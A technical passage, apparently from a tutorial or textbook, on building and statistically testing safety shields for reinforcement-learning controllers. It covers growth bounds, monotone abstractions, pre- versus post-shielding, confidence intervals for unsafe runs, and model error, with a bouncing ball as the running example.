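A single constant $L$ treats all coordinates alike. In the example above, only the height needs the factor 1.1, because a difference in velocity stays the same in free flight. A growth bound gives each coordinate its own limit. Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, define it as a function $\kappa$ that bounds how far an end state can lie from the simulated one, coordinate by coordinate. When the designer knows the differential equations, $\kappa$ has the formula

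$$\kappa(r) = e^{G\tau} r + \int_0^\tau e^{Gs}\,\bar w\,ds,$$

where $r$ lists the cell's half-widths, $\tau$ is the decision period and $\bar w$ is the largest disturbance in each coordinate. Each entry $G_{ij}$ is an upper limit on how strongly coordinate $j$ affects the rate of change of coordinate $i$. For $i \ne j$ it limits the size of the effect, whatever its sign.

In free flight, the ball's height changes at rate $v$ and its velocity at a constant rate, so

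$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad e^{0.1G} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The half-widths for height and velocity, both 0.01, become 0.011 and 0.010. The smaller box covers velocities from −3.981 to −3.961 m/s and touches exactly the four true successors.

The diagonal entries of $G$ may be negative, so the bound can also show that a set shrinks. If a variable decays at twice its own value per second, $G_{11} = -2$, and the half-width falls to $e^{-2}$, or about 14%, of its initial value over a one-second period.

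### Why a bounce defeats both bounds

No finite $L$ exists in a cell where the ball lands before the next decision from some states but not from others. Suppose two balls fall at 10.49 m/s, one from 1.0980 m and the other from 1.0981 m. After 0.1 seconds, the lower ball has just bounced and, with the strongest damping, is rising at 9.75 m/s, while the other is still falling at 11.47 m/s. A height difference of 0.0001 m has led to a velocity difference of about 21.2 m/s, so $L$ would have to be at least 212,000. Two starting heights closer to the dividing line, one on each side, would require an even larger $L$.

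The remedy is to split the cell by mode. For the ball, this means separating the states where it bounces from those where it doesn't, along the line $p + 0.1v = 0.04905$. Each part then needs its own sample and constant. Where the ball bounces, the constant also depends on the landing speed $u$. A small change in starting height changes the final velocity by $9.81(1+\beta)/u$ times as much, where $\beta$ is the share of speed that the ball keeps in a bounce. With $\beta = 0.85$, this factor is about 1.6 at a landing speed of 11.5 m/s and 18 at 1 m/s.

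A designer can't tell from a black-box simulator where the dividing lines are. The simulator may report its current mode, but only along the runs that the designer simulates, so the designer won't find a mode that no run enters. In the six-cell example, *hold* halves all distances outside the window, so a designer who doesn't know about the window would choose $L = 0.5$. From the centre of $C_2$, the simulation ends at 2.485, and the enlarged interval runs from 2.235 to 2.735. This interval lies entirely in $C_2$, so the program again misses the jump to $C_5$. If the designer also enlarges the end states of *drift* with $L = 1$, the program produces the same faulty shield as before, but the shield now appears to be proven correct.

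### Constants estimated from data

If nobody can derive $L$, the designer can try to measure it. The largest ratio seen between any two simulations is too low unless the sample happens to contain the worst pair. Kazemi and colleagues therefore extrapolate beyond the data. For each action, their program

1. draws many pairs of nearby states, simulates both states of each pair, and divides the distance between their end states by the distance between their starting states,
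2. keeps the largest ratio,
3. repeats both steps to obtain a list of largest ratios, and
4. fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, and uses that limit as $L$.

The choice of distribution requires a finite limit. Kazemi and colleagues assume that one exists, since they consider systems whose state follows a differential equation without jumps. Applied to *hold* in the six-cell example, the procedure could easily fail without warning. If the states lie between 1 and 5 and the two states of a pair are at most 0.001 apart, there is about a 78% chance that none of a thousand random pairs straddles an edge of the window. Every ratio would then be exactly 0.5.

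Kazemi and colleagues use the estimated $L$ to fit a growth bound for each cell and action from random simulations. They add a margin $\gamma$ to cover the states between the samples. For a system without disturbances and a cell with half-width $\eta$ in each of $k$ dimensions, the margin is

$$\gamma = 4L\eta\,\varepsilon^{1/k},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance that determines the number of samples. With $n_x$ cells, $n_u$ actions and an error probability of $\beta$ for each pair, the whole table is sound with confidence at least $1 - n_x n_u \beta$.

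This is a stronger claim than a PAC bound on the missed mass. With the stated confidence, the table has no missing successors, so the guarantee extends to runs of any length. But the confidence covers only the random choice of samples, and it holds only if $L$ is correct. If the designer had a correct $L$, a single simulation from the centre of each cell, enlarged by $L\eta$, would be sound, and the additional samples would only make the successor sets smaller.

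They also take a lot of computation. To keep the margin at a tenth of $L\eta$, the designer needs $\varepsilon = 0.025^k$. For 1.8 million cell-action pairs and 99% confidence in the whole table, the scenario bound from the section on sample sizes requires about 80,000 points per pair in two dimensions and 4 million in three. A larger margin needs fewer points but adds false successors.

*Scen-Opt* (2026), which presents a toolbox for such sampled optimisation problems, includes a growth bound for a vehicle with three state variables. The starting set was a cube with a half-width of 0.8. With a margin of 0.067 and an error probability of $10^{-6}$, the computed bounds were 0.871, 0.874 and 0.867. The upper limit on the risk (the probability that a new sample violates the fitted constraints) was 1.03%. A margin removes this risk only if it is large enough for the system's true Lipschitz constant.

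*Data-Driven Synthesis of Symbolic Abstractions with Guaranteed Confidence* (2022) takes a related approach. It bounds the mismatch between the real system and its finite model instead of enlarging individual successor sets. A designer can allow for this mismatch by moving the safety limits inwards. The paper's test cases are a DC motor and a jet engine compressor.

Zhang and Soudjani (2025) prove in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* that, for systems with random noise, an estimated Lipschitz constant converges to the true one as the amount of data grows. The constant bounds how fast the probability density of the next state changes with the current state. With $n$ samples in $k$ dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+k)}$, so halving it takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six.

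The result holds with high probability and only in the limit, so the designer can't use it to confirm that a particular finite sample is large enough. It also requires a smooth density with bounded derivatives. The ball has no such density, because in free flight it has one possible next state, and after a bounce its possible next states lie on a curve. Gaussian noise would satisfy the conditions, but it can move a system into any cell. Every sound successor set would then contain the whole grid, including the unsafe cells, so the opponent would win the safety game from every cell. Zhang and Soudjani avoid this by building an interval Markov decision process instead of a safety game.

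### Systems that preserve order

For some systems, two simulations per cell and action are enough in any number of dimensions. Write $x \le y$ if every coordinate of $x$ is at most the same coordinate of $y$. A system is monotone if $x \le y$ implies $f(x,a) \le f(y,a)$. Let $l$ and $h$ be the lowest and highest corners of a cell. Every state $x$ in the cell satisfies $l \le x \le h$, so

$$f(l,a) \le f(x,a) \le f(h,a).$$

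All end states therefore lie in the box between the two simulated end states, and the program records every cell that this box touches. In six dimensions, the program simulates 2 corners instead of all 64, and it needs no Lipschitz constant.

Suppose water flows from an upper tank into a lower one. In each period, the upper tank gains 1.2 litres and passes a fifth of its previous contents to the lower tank, which loses a tenth of its own:

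$$x_1' = 0.8\,x_1 + 1.2, \qquad x_2' = 0.2\,x_1 + 0.9\,x_2.$$

Starting with more water in either tank never leads to less water in any tank, so the system is monotone. For example, one cell has 4 to 5 litres in the upper tank and 6 to 7 in the lower. Its lowest corner leads to $(4.4, 6.2)$ and its highest to $(5.2, 7.3)$. On a grid of width 1, the box between these two points touches four cells, and the tanks can reach all four. In other cases the box contains false successors, since the true end states may fill only part of it.

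*Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that a differentiable system passes if no partial derivative $\partial f_i/\partial x_j$ is ever negative. Reversing the sign of some coordinates can make other systems pass. For example, if two species suppress each other, the designer can count one of them in negative numbers. The paper's definition of a monotone system also requires it to preserve order when disturbances increase. The program then simulates the lowest corner with the smallest disturbance and the highest corner with the largest, if the simulator accepts the disturbance as an input.

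The sample points don't have to lie at the corners, so the method can use data from earlier runs. Every state in the cell starts below $(5.3, 7.2)$, so if a recorded run of the two tanks went from $(5.3, 7.2)$ to $(5.44, 7.54)$, no state in the cell can end above $(5.44, 7.54)$.

### When the order proves that no shield exists

Failing to find a shield usually doesn't prove that none exists. For monotone systems, Saoud and colleagues can sometimes determine whether one exists, if lowering a safe state always leaves it safe under the specification. This condition holds for limits on overflow, but not for a requirement that a tank never run dry.

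One method builds two finite models on the same grid. The upper model treats every state in a cell as if it were at the highest corner, so a controller that works in this model also works on the real system. The lower model uses the lowest corner, which is the favourable case, so if no controller works in this model, none works on the real system.

In between, the lower model may have a controller while the upper one has none. Saoud and colleagues show how finer cells narrow this gap. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be an upper limit on $\partial f_i/\partial x_j$ and $\eta_j$ the largest cell width in dimension $j$. If the lower model has a controller that still works when an opponent can shift coordinate $i$ of every next state by up to

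$$\varepsilon_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\eta_j,$$

then that controller also works in the upper model, with the safety limits relaxed by at most one cell width. For the two tanks on a grid of width 1, the shifts are 0.8 and 1.1 litres. With cells of width 0.1, they are 0.08 and 0.11.

### Mixed-monotone systems

In many systems, raising one variable pushes another down. Suppose that

$$x_1' = x_1 - 0.8\,x_2, \qquad x_2' = x_2 + 0.8\,x_1.$$

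Changing the signs of the variables cannot make this system monotone. In the cell with $x_1$ from 2 to 3 and $x_2$ from 1 to 2, the lowest corner leads to $x_1' = 1.2$ and the highest to $x_1' = 1.4$. The true range of $x_1'$ is 0.4 to 2.2, so the two-corner method would miss successors below 1.2 and above 1.4.

The extension to mixed-monotone systems uses a function $g(x,y)$ that increases with $x$, decreases with $y$, and equals $f(x)$ when $y = x$. (The increases and decreases need not be strict.) For every state $x$ in the cell,

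$$g(l,h) \le f(x) \le g(h,l).$$

In the example, $g_1(x,y) = x_1 - 0.8\,y_2$ and $g_2(x,y) = x_2 + 0.8\,x_1$. The lower limit for $x_1'$ is $2 - 1.6 = 0.4$ and the upper limit is $3 - 0.8 = 2.2$, which are exactly the limits of the true range.

The program can find the limits without a formula for $g$ if each variable's effect on each coordinate has a known sign throughout the cell. It simulates the corners where each coordinate's next value is lowest and highest, which takes at most two simulations per coordinate, or 12 in six dimensions. Here $x_1'$ is lowest at $(2,2)$ and highest at $(3,1)$. If a sign changes inside the cell, the designer needs the formula or an upper bound on the size of the effect.

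Bounces also break the order. In free flight, the ball's motion is monotone, because raising its initial height or upward velocity never lowers its later height or upward velocity. But in the earlier pair of falling balls, the one that started lower was rising after 0.1 seconds, while the higher one was still falling. A program can detect such a reversal between two simulated corners, but not one that occurs only at points between them, as in $C_2$, where both ends of the cell keep their order under *hold* and the window is in the middle.

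### What each route requires

| Method | What the designer must know | Cost per cell and action | Guarantee | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling alone | Nothing beyond the simulator | $n^k$ simulations on a lattice | None for unsampled states; random points can give a PAC bound | Missing successors |
| Reachability analysis | The equations, including all jumps | About 20 ms for the ball, often more for nonlinear systems | Sound | False successors from enlarged shapes |
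| Lipschitz or growth bound | A correct bound and the location of any jumps | One simulation or more | Sound | False successors from large boxes |
| Growth bound from data | That the motion has no jumps, and a correct Lipschitz constant for the margin | Often thousands of simulations | Sound with a stated confidence | A constant that is too low |
| Monotone corners | That the system preserves order | 2 simulations | Sound | False successors in parts of the box that the system can't reach |
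| Mixed-monotone corners | The sign of each effect | At most $2k$ simulations | Sound | The same |

### Sampling first and verifying afterwards

The designer can combine these methods by using sampling to find a candidate shield and a sound method to check it. The program

1. solves the sampled game and keeps its safe cells $W$ and allowed actions,
2. computes a sound successor set only for those cells and actions,
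3. forbids every action whose sound successor set contains a cell outside $W$,
4. deletes every cell that has no allowed action left, and
5. repeats steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

This produces the same shield as a complete sound table. Every sampled successor is a true successor, so any cell that is safe in the sound game is also safe in the sampled game, and the program starts with all the cells it needs. The program saves the time a reachability tool would spend on cells and actions that sampling had already ruled out. At the rate of the JuliaReach experiment, checking 100,000 cell-action pairs would take about 34 minutes.

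With a known Lipschitz constant $L$, the check may need no new simulations. The program only has to confirm that each stored end state lies more than $Lr$ away from every deleted or unsafe cell, and from the region outside the grid if that is unsafe. This applies a general condition from the survey by Samari and colleagues. If a quantity's largest value at the samples is $\mu^*$, then $\mu^* + Lr \le 0$ is enough to prove that the quantity never exceeds zero at any state in between.

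An action that fails the check isn't necessarily dangerous, because the unsafe successor may be a state the system can't actually reach. Before forbidding the action, the program can repeat the check with a shorter time step or smaller boxes. It can reserve the most demanding computations for the few actions where the result changes the shield.

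## Training under the shield and testing the result

An agent still has to choose among the actions that the finished shield allows. The designer can train the agent under the shield, which Brorholt and colleagues call pre-shielding, or train it without the shield and add the shield afterwards to correct its actions, which they call post-shielding. Either way, the designer has to test the agent and the shield together, because a shield built from samples is not guaranteed to be safe.

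### Before or after training

With pre-shielding, the agent chooses only from the allowed set $\sigma(s)$, starting with its first training run. With post-shielding, the agent trains without a shield. Once it is in use, the shield replaces any forbidden action the agent picks with an allowed one.

Alshiekh and colleagues use two similar terms differently. Their "preemptive" shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, and their "post-posed" shield corrects the agent's choice. Both can operate during training.

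A learning algorithm needs a small change to work with a list of allowed actions. In Q-learning, the agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step to a new state $s'$ with reward $r$, it moves this estimate towards

$$r + \lambda \max_{a' \in \sigma(s')} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\lambda$ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. As *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey, explains, the maximum covers only the allowed actions. If it covered all actions, the agent could overvalue a state because of an action that the shield will never let it take there.

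With pre-shielding, the reward no longer has to discourage accidents. In Brorholt and colleagues' 2025 ball model, the reward consisted only of a penalty for each hit. Without a shield, the agent learned never to hit the ball, which came to rest in all 10,000 test runs. Trained with the same reward under the shield, the agent kept the ball in the air with about 35 hits per 120-second run, and none of 10,000 runs was unsafe.

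Post-shielding tends to perform worse because the shield interrupts a plan that the agent learned without it. An agent that has learned to wait keeps waiting until the shield forces a hit, even if an earlier hit would have been better. The corrections also lead the agent into unfamiliar states. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), which studies robots controlled by neural networks that turn images and instructions into movements, describes how a safety filter changes the actions a robot executes and therefore the states it visits later.

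In the 2023 experiments, pre-shielded agents outperformed post-shielded ones. Brorholt and colleagues also tried to improve the post-shield for the car that follows another car. When the post-shield intervenes, several actions may be allowed, and the baseline picks one at random. The researchers compared this baseline with three other rules for choosing the action, using an agent trained for 12,000 episodes with a penalty of 10 for accidents.

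| Setup | Average cost | Change | Average interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random allowed action | 11,371 | – | 13.50 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | +3.7% | 11.43 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | −5.3% | 17.43 |
| Post-shield, agent's preferred allowed action | 11,493 | +1.1% | 14.55 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | −39.2% | – |

(The paper lists −1.1% for the agent's preferred action, but the cost it reports is above the baseline.) The best of the three correction rules reduced the cost by 5.3%, while training under the shield reduced it by 39.2%. A better rule changes only what happens when the shield intervenes, and the agent's other decisions still follow a policy learned without the shield.

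*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training under a shield can still lead to the best policy that respects the safety constraint. But a shield built on a grid also forbids some harmless actions, so the best policy it allows may perform worse than the best safe policy.

### Learning from corrected actions

If the shield corrects the agent during training, the agent proposes one action and the system executes another. The designer has to decide which action the agent learns from. The 2022 survey lists four options:

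- the proposed action, with the reward that the executed action earned
- the proposed action, with that reward minus a penalty for needing correction
- the executed action, with its reward
- both the penalised proposal and the executed action

The survey compared these options on a simulated quadrotor drone, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Learning from the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest corrections. On average, these agents earned more reward than agents trained without a safety mechanism.

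In the same experiments, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned more reward on average than restricting the agent's choice in advance. This is consistent with the 2023 result, because both mechanisms were active during training. The survey's method for restricting continuous actions was also crude, since it required the safe actions to form a box centred in the full range. The survey found that restricting the choice was easy and worked well for a short list of actions, such as *hit* and *nohit*.

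An agent trained under a shield still needs the shield afterwards. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers the filtered action, so the policy is not safe without the filter. A pre-shielded agent has also never tried the forbidden actions, so its estimates for them may be arbitrary. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) keeps the same filter in training and in use, so the agent learns to avoid corrections.

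### When no action is allowed

Under a sampled shield, a run can reach a cell with no allowed action, because sampling may have missed a transition into a deleted cell. The designer therefore needs a fallback rule before the first run.

The simplest fallback is a failsafe action, such as switching the machine off, if one exists. Otherwise, the program can store the round in which it deleted each cell. The fallback then finds the earliest round in which any of an action's successor cells was deleted, and picks the action for which that round is latest. This maximises the number of decisions the opponent needs to force an accident. The real system may well recover in that time, since it has less freedom than the opponent.

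During training, the program can end or reset a run whenever the state leaves the current safe set, as Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) do in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*. But in a test, ending the run and counting it as safe would hide accidents, so the run should continue under the fallback rule that the finished machine will use.

The program should also record the previous cell and the action that led there. If the previous cell was safe and the shield allowed the action, the run has reached a successor that is missing from the table. The designer can add it and solve the game again.

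### Counting unsafe runs

To test the result, the designer simulates many complete runs and counts the unsafe ones. Suppose that each run is independently unsafe with probability $p$. All $N$ runs are then safe with probability $(1-p)^N$. A two-sided 99% confidence interval allows a 0.5% error at each end, so if no run is unsafe, its upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability equals 0.005:

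$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.005^{1/N} \approx \frac{5.3}{N}.$$

If $k$ runs are unsafe, the upper limit is the solution of

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{N}{i} p^i (1-p)^{N-i} = 0.005.$$

This is the Clopper–Pearson interval from the section on sample sizes, and UPPAAL computes it too. According to UPPAAL's *Verifying Requirements*, the method is conservative, meaning its intervals contain the true probability at least as often as the confidence level specifies. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024) describes the same requirement for statistical model checkers in general.

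An exact interval needs far fewer runs than a general-purpose bound when accidents are rare. UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals* compares it with the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, which requires $\ln(2/\alpha)/(2\varepsilon^2)$ runs to estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$ with confidence $1-\alpha$. For $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and 99% confidence, that is about 2.6 trillion runs. With the exact interval, 5.3 million runs without an accident give an upper limit of one in a million on the accident probability.

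The designer should specify the number of runs in the query. Otherwise, UPPAAL stops as soon as the confidence interval is narrow enough. With the default settings and a very rare event, this can happen after only 72 runs, when the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the event's probability is still about 5%.

### Reading the published intervals

The formula gives the following limits for tests without an unsafe run.

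| Runs | Upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run | Lower limit on the probability of a safe run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0053 | 99.47% |
| 10,000 | 0.00053 | 99.947% |
| 1 million | 0.0000053 | 99.9995% |
| 5.3 million | 0.0000010 | 99.9999% |

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues described testing each shield with a million runs. For the car, the voltage converter and the oil pump, they report an interval of [99.9995%, 100%], which is consistent with a million runs. For the bouncing ball they report [99.9999%, 100%], which would take about 5.3 million runs. Rounding does not explain the difference, since even a lower limit of 99.99985%, the smallest that rounds to 99.9999%, would take 3.5 million. If the ball's shields also had a million runs each, their interval should be [99.9995%, 100%] as well.

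The 2025 paper contains a discrepancy in the other direction. From 10,000 runs of the trained ball player, Brorholt and colleagues report an interval of [0, 0.00053] for the probability of an accident, as the formula predicts. In a caption, they describe the shields for four models as at least 99.47% safe, based on tests of the same size. The figure for 10,000 runs is 99.947%, and 99.47% would fit a test of 1,000 runs, so the caption may have lost a digit. The printed claim is still true but weaker than the test supports.

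### What the interval covers

The interval applies only to the combination of agent, shield, fallback rule, distribution of starting states, run length and simulator used in the runs. The real system may differ from the simulator (see the next section).

A test of balls dropped from 7 to 10 m gives little evidence about a ball that starts at 5 m, so the starting states limit the claim. The run length also matters, because a ball that can no longer climb to 4 m keeps bouncing for a while before it comes to rest. From just below 4 m, this takes about ten seconds if the ball loses as much speed as possible at each bounce, and more than 50 seconds if it loses as little as possible. If the ball loses too much energy near the end of a 120-second run, the run ends before the accident and counts as safe. To catch such cases, the tester can simulate a further minute or count every run that enters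 a deleted cell as unsafe. Counting deleted cells is stricter, because the real ball can sometimes recover after entering one.

Second, the risk adds up the longer the system runs. Even if every 120-second period were as safe as the first, a limit of 5.3 in a million per period would still allow a 75% risk over a year of continuous operation. Later periods may also be riskier, since they don't begin from the tested starting states.

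The same formula applies when each sample is a whole training run. Hashimoto and colleagues trained agents to drive a car out of a valley, using 30 random seeds for each method. With deep Q-learning, the shield raised the number of training runs without unsafe steps from 9 to 30, and the number of agents that reached the goal from 23 to 28. With SARSA, another learning algorithm, the shield also raised the number of safe runs from 9 to 30, but the number of agents that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20. The shield clearly improved safety, but even with 30 safe runs out of 30, the upper limit on the share of unsafe runs is 16% at 99% confidence.

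### Choosing an agent for the test

In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues tested the shield with a random agent because it challenges a shield more than a trained agent that has learned caution. However, the interval from that test applies only to the random agent. They simulated only 1,000 runs of each trained agent, to compare costs. Even if all 1,000 runs of an agent were safe, the upper limit on its probability of an unsafe run would be 0.53%.

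For the ball, a random agent is also a fairly easy test of the shield. When the ball drops from 7 m, a hit adds energy at any of the first five decisions, while the ball is falling at less than 4 m/s. A random agent misses all five chances in only one of 32 drops on average. Even after the weakest bounce, it gets eight or nine more chances, so the shield rarely has to force a hit. An agent that always chooses *nohit* leaves every hit to the shield and repeatedly brings the ball back to the edge of the safe set.

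For a harder test, the designer can train an agent to break the shield. The agent can choose only actions the shield allows, but it earns a reward for causing an accident. If accidents are too rare to learn from, the designer can also reward it for reaching cells where the shield leaves only one action. Such an agent can find long sequences of choices that a random agent would almost never produce. With two allowed actions at each step, a random agent picks a given sequence of 30 choices about once in a billion attempts.

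An accident caused by the hostile agent shows that the shield is faulty. If the agent causes none, the designer still has no interval for the accident probability of other agents, because a better-trained attacker might succeed. Only an agent that maximised this probability would give an upper limit for all others, and training is not guaranteed to find one. The designer therefore needs hostile agents to look for faults and the final agent to compute the interval.

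Retraining changes which states the agent visits and what it does there, so the old interval does not apply to the new policy, even if only the random seed changes.

### Repairing and testing again

When a test finds an unsafe run, the designer will want to repair the shield and check whether the repair worked. Rerunning the same simulations helps with this check but invalidates the confidence interval.

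Suppose a shield has 1,000 separate gaps, each of which causes an accident in one run in a million. The total risk is about 0.1% per run. A test of 10,000 runs finds about ten accidents, and the designer closes the ten gaps responsible. Rerunning the test with the same random seeds now gives no accidents and an upper limit of 0.053% on the risk. But 990 gaps remain, so the true risk is 0.099%, almost twice that limit. Another 10,000 runs with new seeds would produce about ten more accidents on average.

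As with an adaptively refined grid, the remedy is to keep the data for finding faults apart from the data for the final test. Hashimoto and colleagues do this for a shield that grows while the agent learns. They assume a linear Markov decision process, in which the transition probabilities are a linear function of known features of the state and action. Their shield relies on a set of states from which some policy can keep the system inside the set for $N$ steps with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. To update it, the program

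1. runs the agent under the current shield and stores the transitions as "grow" data,
2. computes a larger candidate set from these data,
3. freezes the candidate and collects a fresh batch of certification data,
4. evaluates the candidate once on the fresh batch, with a margin for statistical error, and
5. switches to the new shield if the candidate passes, and otherwise keeps the old one.

Because the candidate was fixed before step 3, the theorem for a fixed set applies to it. The certification data must come from a separate copy of the environment with its own random seed, and the policy that collects them must not depend on anything learned from the grow data. The agent must not train on the certification data. Hashimoto and colleagues require a fresh batch for every update, because reusing one batch for several candidates would need a further statistical correction. They tuned the margin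 by hand in their experiments, so the 30 safe training runs are evidence of how the method works in practice but don't test the theorem's confidence level.

Even with fresh data in each round, a designer who repairs and retests until a version passes gives each inadequate version another chance to pass by luck. If each test has an error probability of 0.5%, the total could reach 5% over ten rounds. To keep the total within 0.5%, the designer can divide that probability among the planned rounds. With ten rounds, each test then needs 7.6 million safe runs instead of 5.3 million to establish a limit of one unsafe run in a million.

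### A test plan for one unsafe run in a million

A test that allows no unsafe runs often rejects good controllers. If the true risk is one in ten million, a tenth of the target, a test of 5.3 million runs still has a 41% chance of including an unsafe run. The designer can allow one or two unsafe runs if the test includes more runs.

| Unsafe runs allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing at a true risk of one in ten million |
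|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.30 million | 59% |
| 1 | 7.44 million | 83% |
| 2 | 9.28 million | 93% |

The designer has to choose a row before the test, because if they started with the first row and moved down after each accident, a bad controller would get three chances to pass.

For the bouncing ball, with up to five attempts, the plan could be as follows.

1. Define a run as 120 seconds from rest at a random height between 7 and 10 m. Count it as unsafe if the ball comes to rest during the run or in the minute after it.
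2. Look for faults with 100,000 runs each of a random agent, an agent that never chooses to hit, and an agent trained to break the shield. Repair the shield after every accident. At this stage, the same runs can serve as often as the designer likes.
3. Train the final agent under the repaired shield, then freeze the agent, the shield and the fallback rule.
4. Simulate 11.3 million runs with new random seeds. Accept the controller if at most two are unsafe.
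5. If more than two are unsafe, use those runs to find and repair the faults, return to step 3, and draw new seeds for the next attempt.

Each attempt has an error probability of 0.1%, so the error probability across five attempts is at most 0.5%. A controller with a true risk of one in ten million passes a single attempt 89% of the time. Including the extra minute, one attempt simulates about 20 billion decisions. At the speed of Brorholt and colleagues' 2023 simulations, that would take about seven hours, plus the time the agent needs to choose its actions.

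## When the simulator differs from the real system

Every successor set, bound and test so far describes the simulator. The physical system it imitates, called the plant, may behave differently, and more simulations would repeat the simulator's mistakes. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues write in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2025) that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model". If the model wrongly labels a state as harmless, the shield does not protect against reaching it. A shield also cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

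### Where the two differ

The table gives examples for the bouncing ball on cells of width 0.02.

| Difference | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong parameter | A bounce can leave the real ball only 80% of its speed, but never less than 85% in the simulator | After landing at 10 m/s, the ball may rise at 8.0 m/s instead of at least 8.5, a difference of 25 cells |
| Unmodelled dynamics | Air resistance slows the ball by 0.2 m/s² | The velocity is off by one cell after 0.1 seconds |
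| Integration error | The simulator uses Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a differential equation, with steps of 0.01 seconds | A ball in free flight ends each decision period 4.9 mm too high |
| Late detection of a jump | The simulator checks for the ground every 0.01 seconds | A ball falling at 10 m/s can sink 10 cm into the ground before it bounces, so it lands too fast |
| Sensor error or delay | A reading is 0.01 seconds old | A ball falling at 10 m/s is about five cells away from its reading in both height and velocity |

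Sensor error makes the controller look up the wrong cell, even though the table of successors is correct. The other differences make the table itself wrong, as does leaving a relevant variable out of the grid. A sampled table can then include successors that the real system never reaches, as well as miss some that it does, so the shield may forbid harmless actions as well as allow unsafe ones.

Even a small parameter error can make a shield unsafe. If a bounce can leave the ball with only 80% of its speed, a ball about to land needs 39.24/0.8² = 61.3 joules per kilogram to climb back to 4 m. In the simulator, the minimum is 54.3, so the shield may let the ball fall with too little energy, and no simulated test would reveal the mistake.

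### Enlarging each end state by the model error

Suppose the designer knows a bound $e$ on the model error, meaning that the plant's next state always lies within $e$ of the simulated one in every coordinate. The program then draws a box around every simulated end state, as in the Lipschitz method, but extends it by $Lr + e$ instead of $Lr$. The $Lr$ term is still needed because extending the box by $e$ alone would cover the plant's behaviour only from the sampled points, not from the states between them.

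With cells of width 0.02 and $e = 0.005$, the box is half as wide as a cell. It touches one or two intervals in each dimension, and so up to four cells in two dimensions. For example, one of the corner simulations in the section on sample points ended at 0.436 m with the ball rising at 7.442 m/s. The box covers heights from 0.431 to 0.441 m and velocities from 7.437 to 7.447 m/s. It crosses the grid lines at 0.44 m and 7.44 m/s, so the program records four cells instead of one.

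If end states are spread evenly within their cells, then in two dimensions a quarter of the boxes touch one cell, half touch two and a quarter touch four, for an average of 2.25. In six dimensions a box can touch up to 64 cells, with an average of about 11.

The extra successors can only shrink the safe set, but sometimes they leave it unchanged. In the random walk, a fast move covers at least 0.13 in at most 0.09 units of time. With $e = 0.005$, the opponent can change these to 0.125 and 0.095. On cells of width 0.02, these values still round to 0.12 and 0.10, so the player wins in nine moves as before. With $e = 0.011$, the values become 0.119 and 0.101, which round to 0.10 and 0.12, so the player needs ten moves, which take 1.2 units of time, and loses. Without the grid, the player would still win in 0.909 units of time, so narrower cells could restore the shield.

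For the ball, the opponent can use the model error at every decision. A fall from 7 m takes about 12 decision periods, so an error of 5 mm per period can lower the ball by 6 cm over the fall.

A small $e$ does not work near a jump, because the real ball may have bounced while the simulated one is still falling. At 10 m/s, a height error of 5 mm shifts the landing by 0.5 milliseconds. If a simulated ball would land within 0.5 milliseconds before or after the next decision, the program should record both outcomes, each with its own box.

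### Looking up the wrong cell

Now suppose that each coordinate of the measured state $\hat s$ is within $d$ of the true value. Let $B_d(\hat s)$ be the box of states that the measurement leaves possible, and let $W$ be the set of safe cells. The controller may take only the actions that the shield allows in every safe cell the box touches:

$$\sigma_d(\hat s) = \bigcap_{C \in W,\ C \cap B_d(\hat s) \neq \emptyset} \nu(C).$$

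The true state lies in one of these cells, so every remaining action is safe there. If the run started in a safe cell and the table lists every successor, the true state never enters a deleted cell, so the controller can ignore deleted cells.

The intersection may be empty, since one cell may allow only the first of two actions and its neighbour only the second. This should be rare for the ball, because a hit adds energy and is dangerous only if it sends the ball out of bounds. The designer can rule out an empty intersection by solving the game on overlapping blocks of 2 × 2 cells, if $d$ is less than half the cell width. The controller must choose one action that is safe from every cell in the block, and the opponent picks the next cell and any block that contains it. This gives a safe rule for every possible measurement, but makes the game more pessimistic.

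The blocks are a simple case of what Könighofer and colleagues call partial observability, where the controller sees only part of the state. Finding the best policy under partial observability can be undecidable, but a designer may still be able to compute a cautious shield that allows only some of the safe actions. For sensors that occasionally fail altogether, Könighofer and colleagues suggest giving failures a probability, because ignoring them is too optimistic and a game in which the opponent can always switch off the sensors is usually unwinnable.

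A constant delay is easier to handle, because the program can simulate forward from the old reading to the present. Then only variation in the delay adds to $d$. At 10 m/s, a variation of 0.5 milliseconds adds 5 mm.

### Measuring the model error

To estimate $e$, the designer runs the simulator from the same state and with the same action as each recorded step of the plant. For each step, the designer takes the largest difference in any coordinate between the two next states. If outcomes are random, the designer compares the plant's next state with the closest one the simulator can produce.

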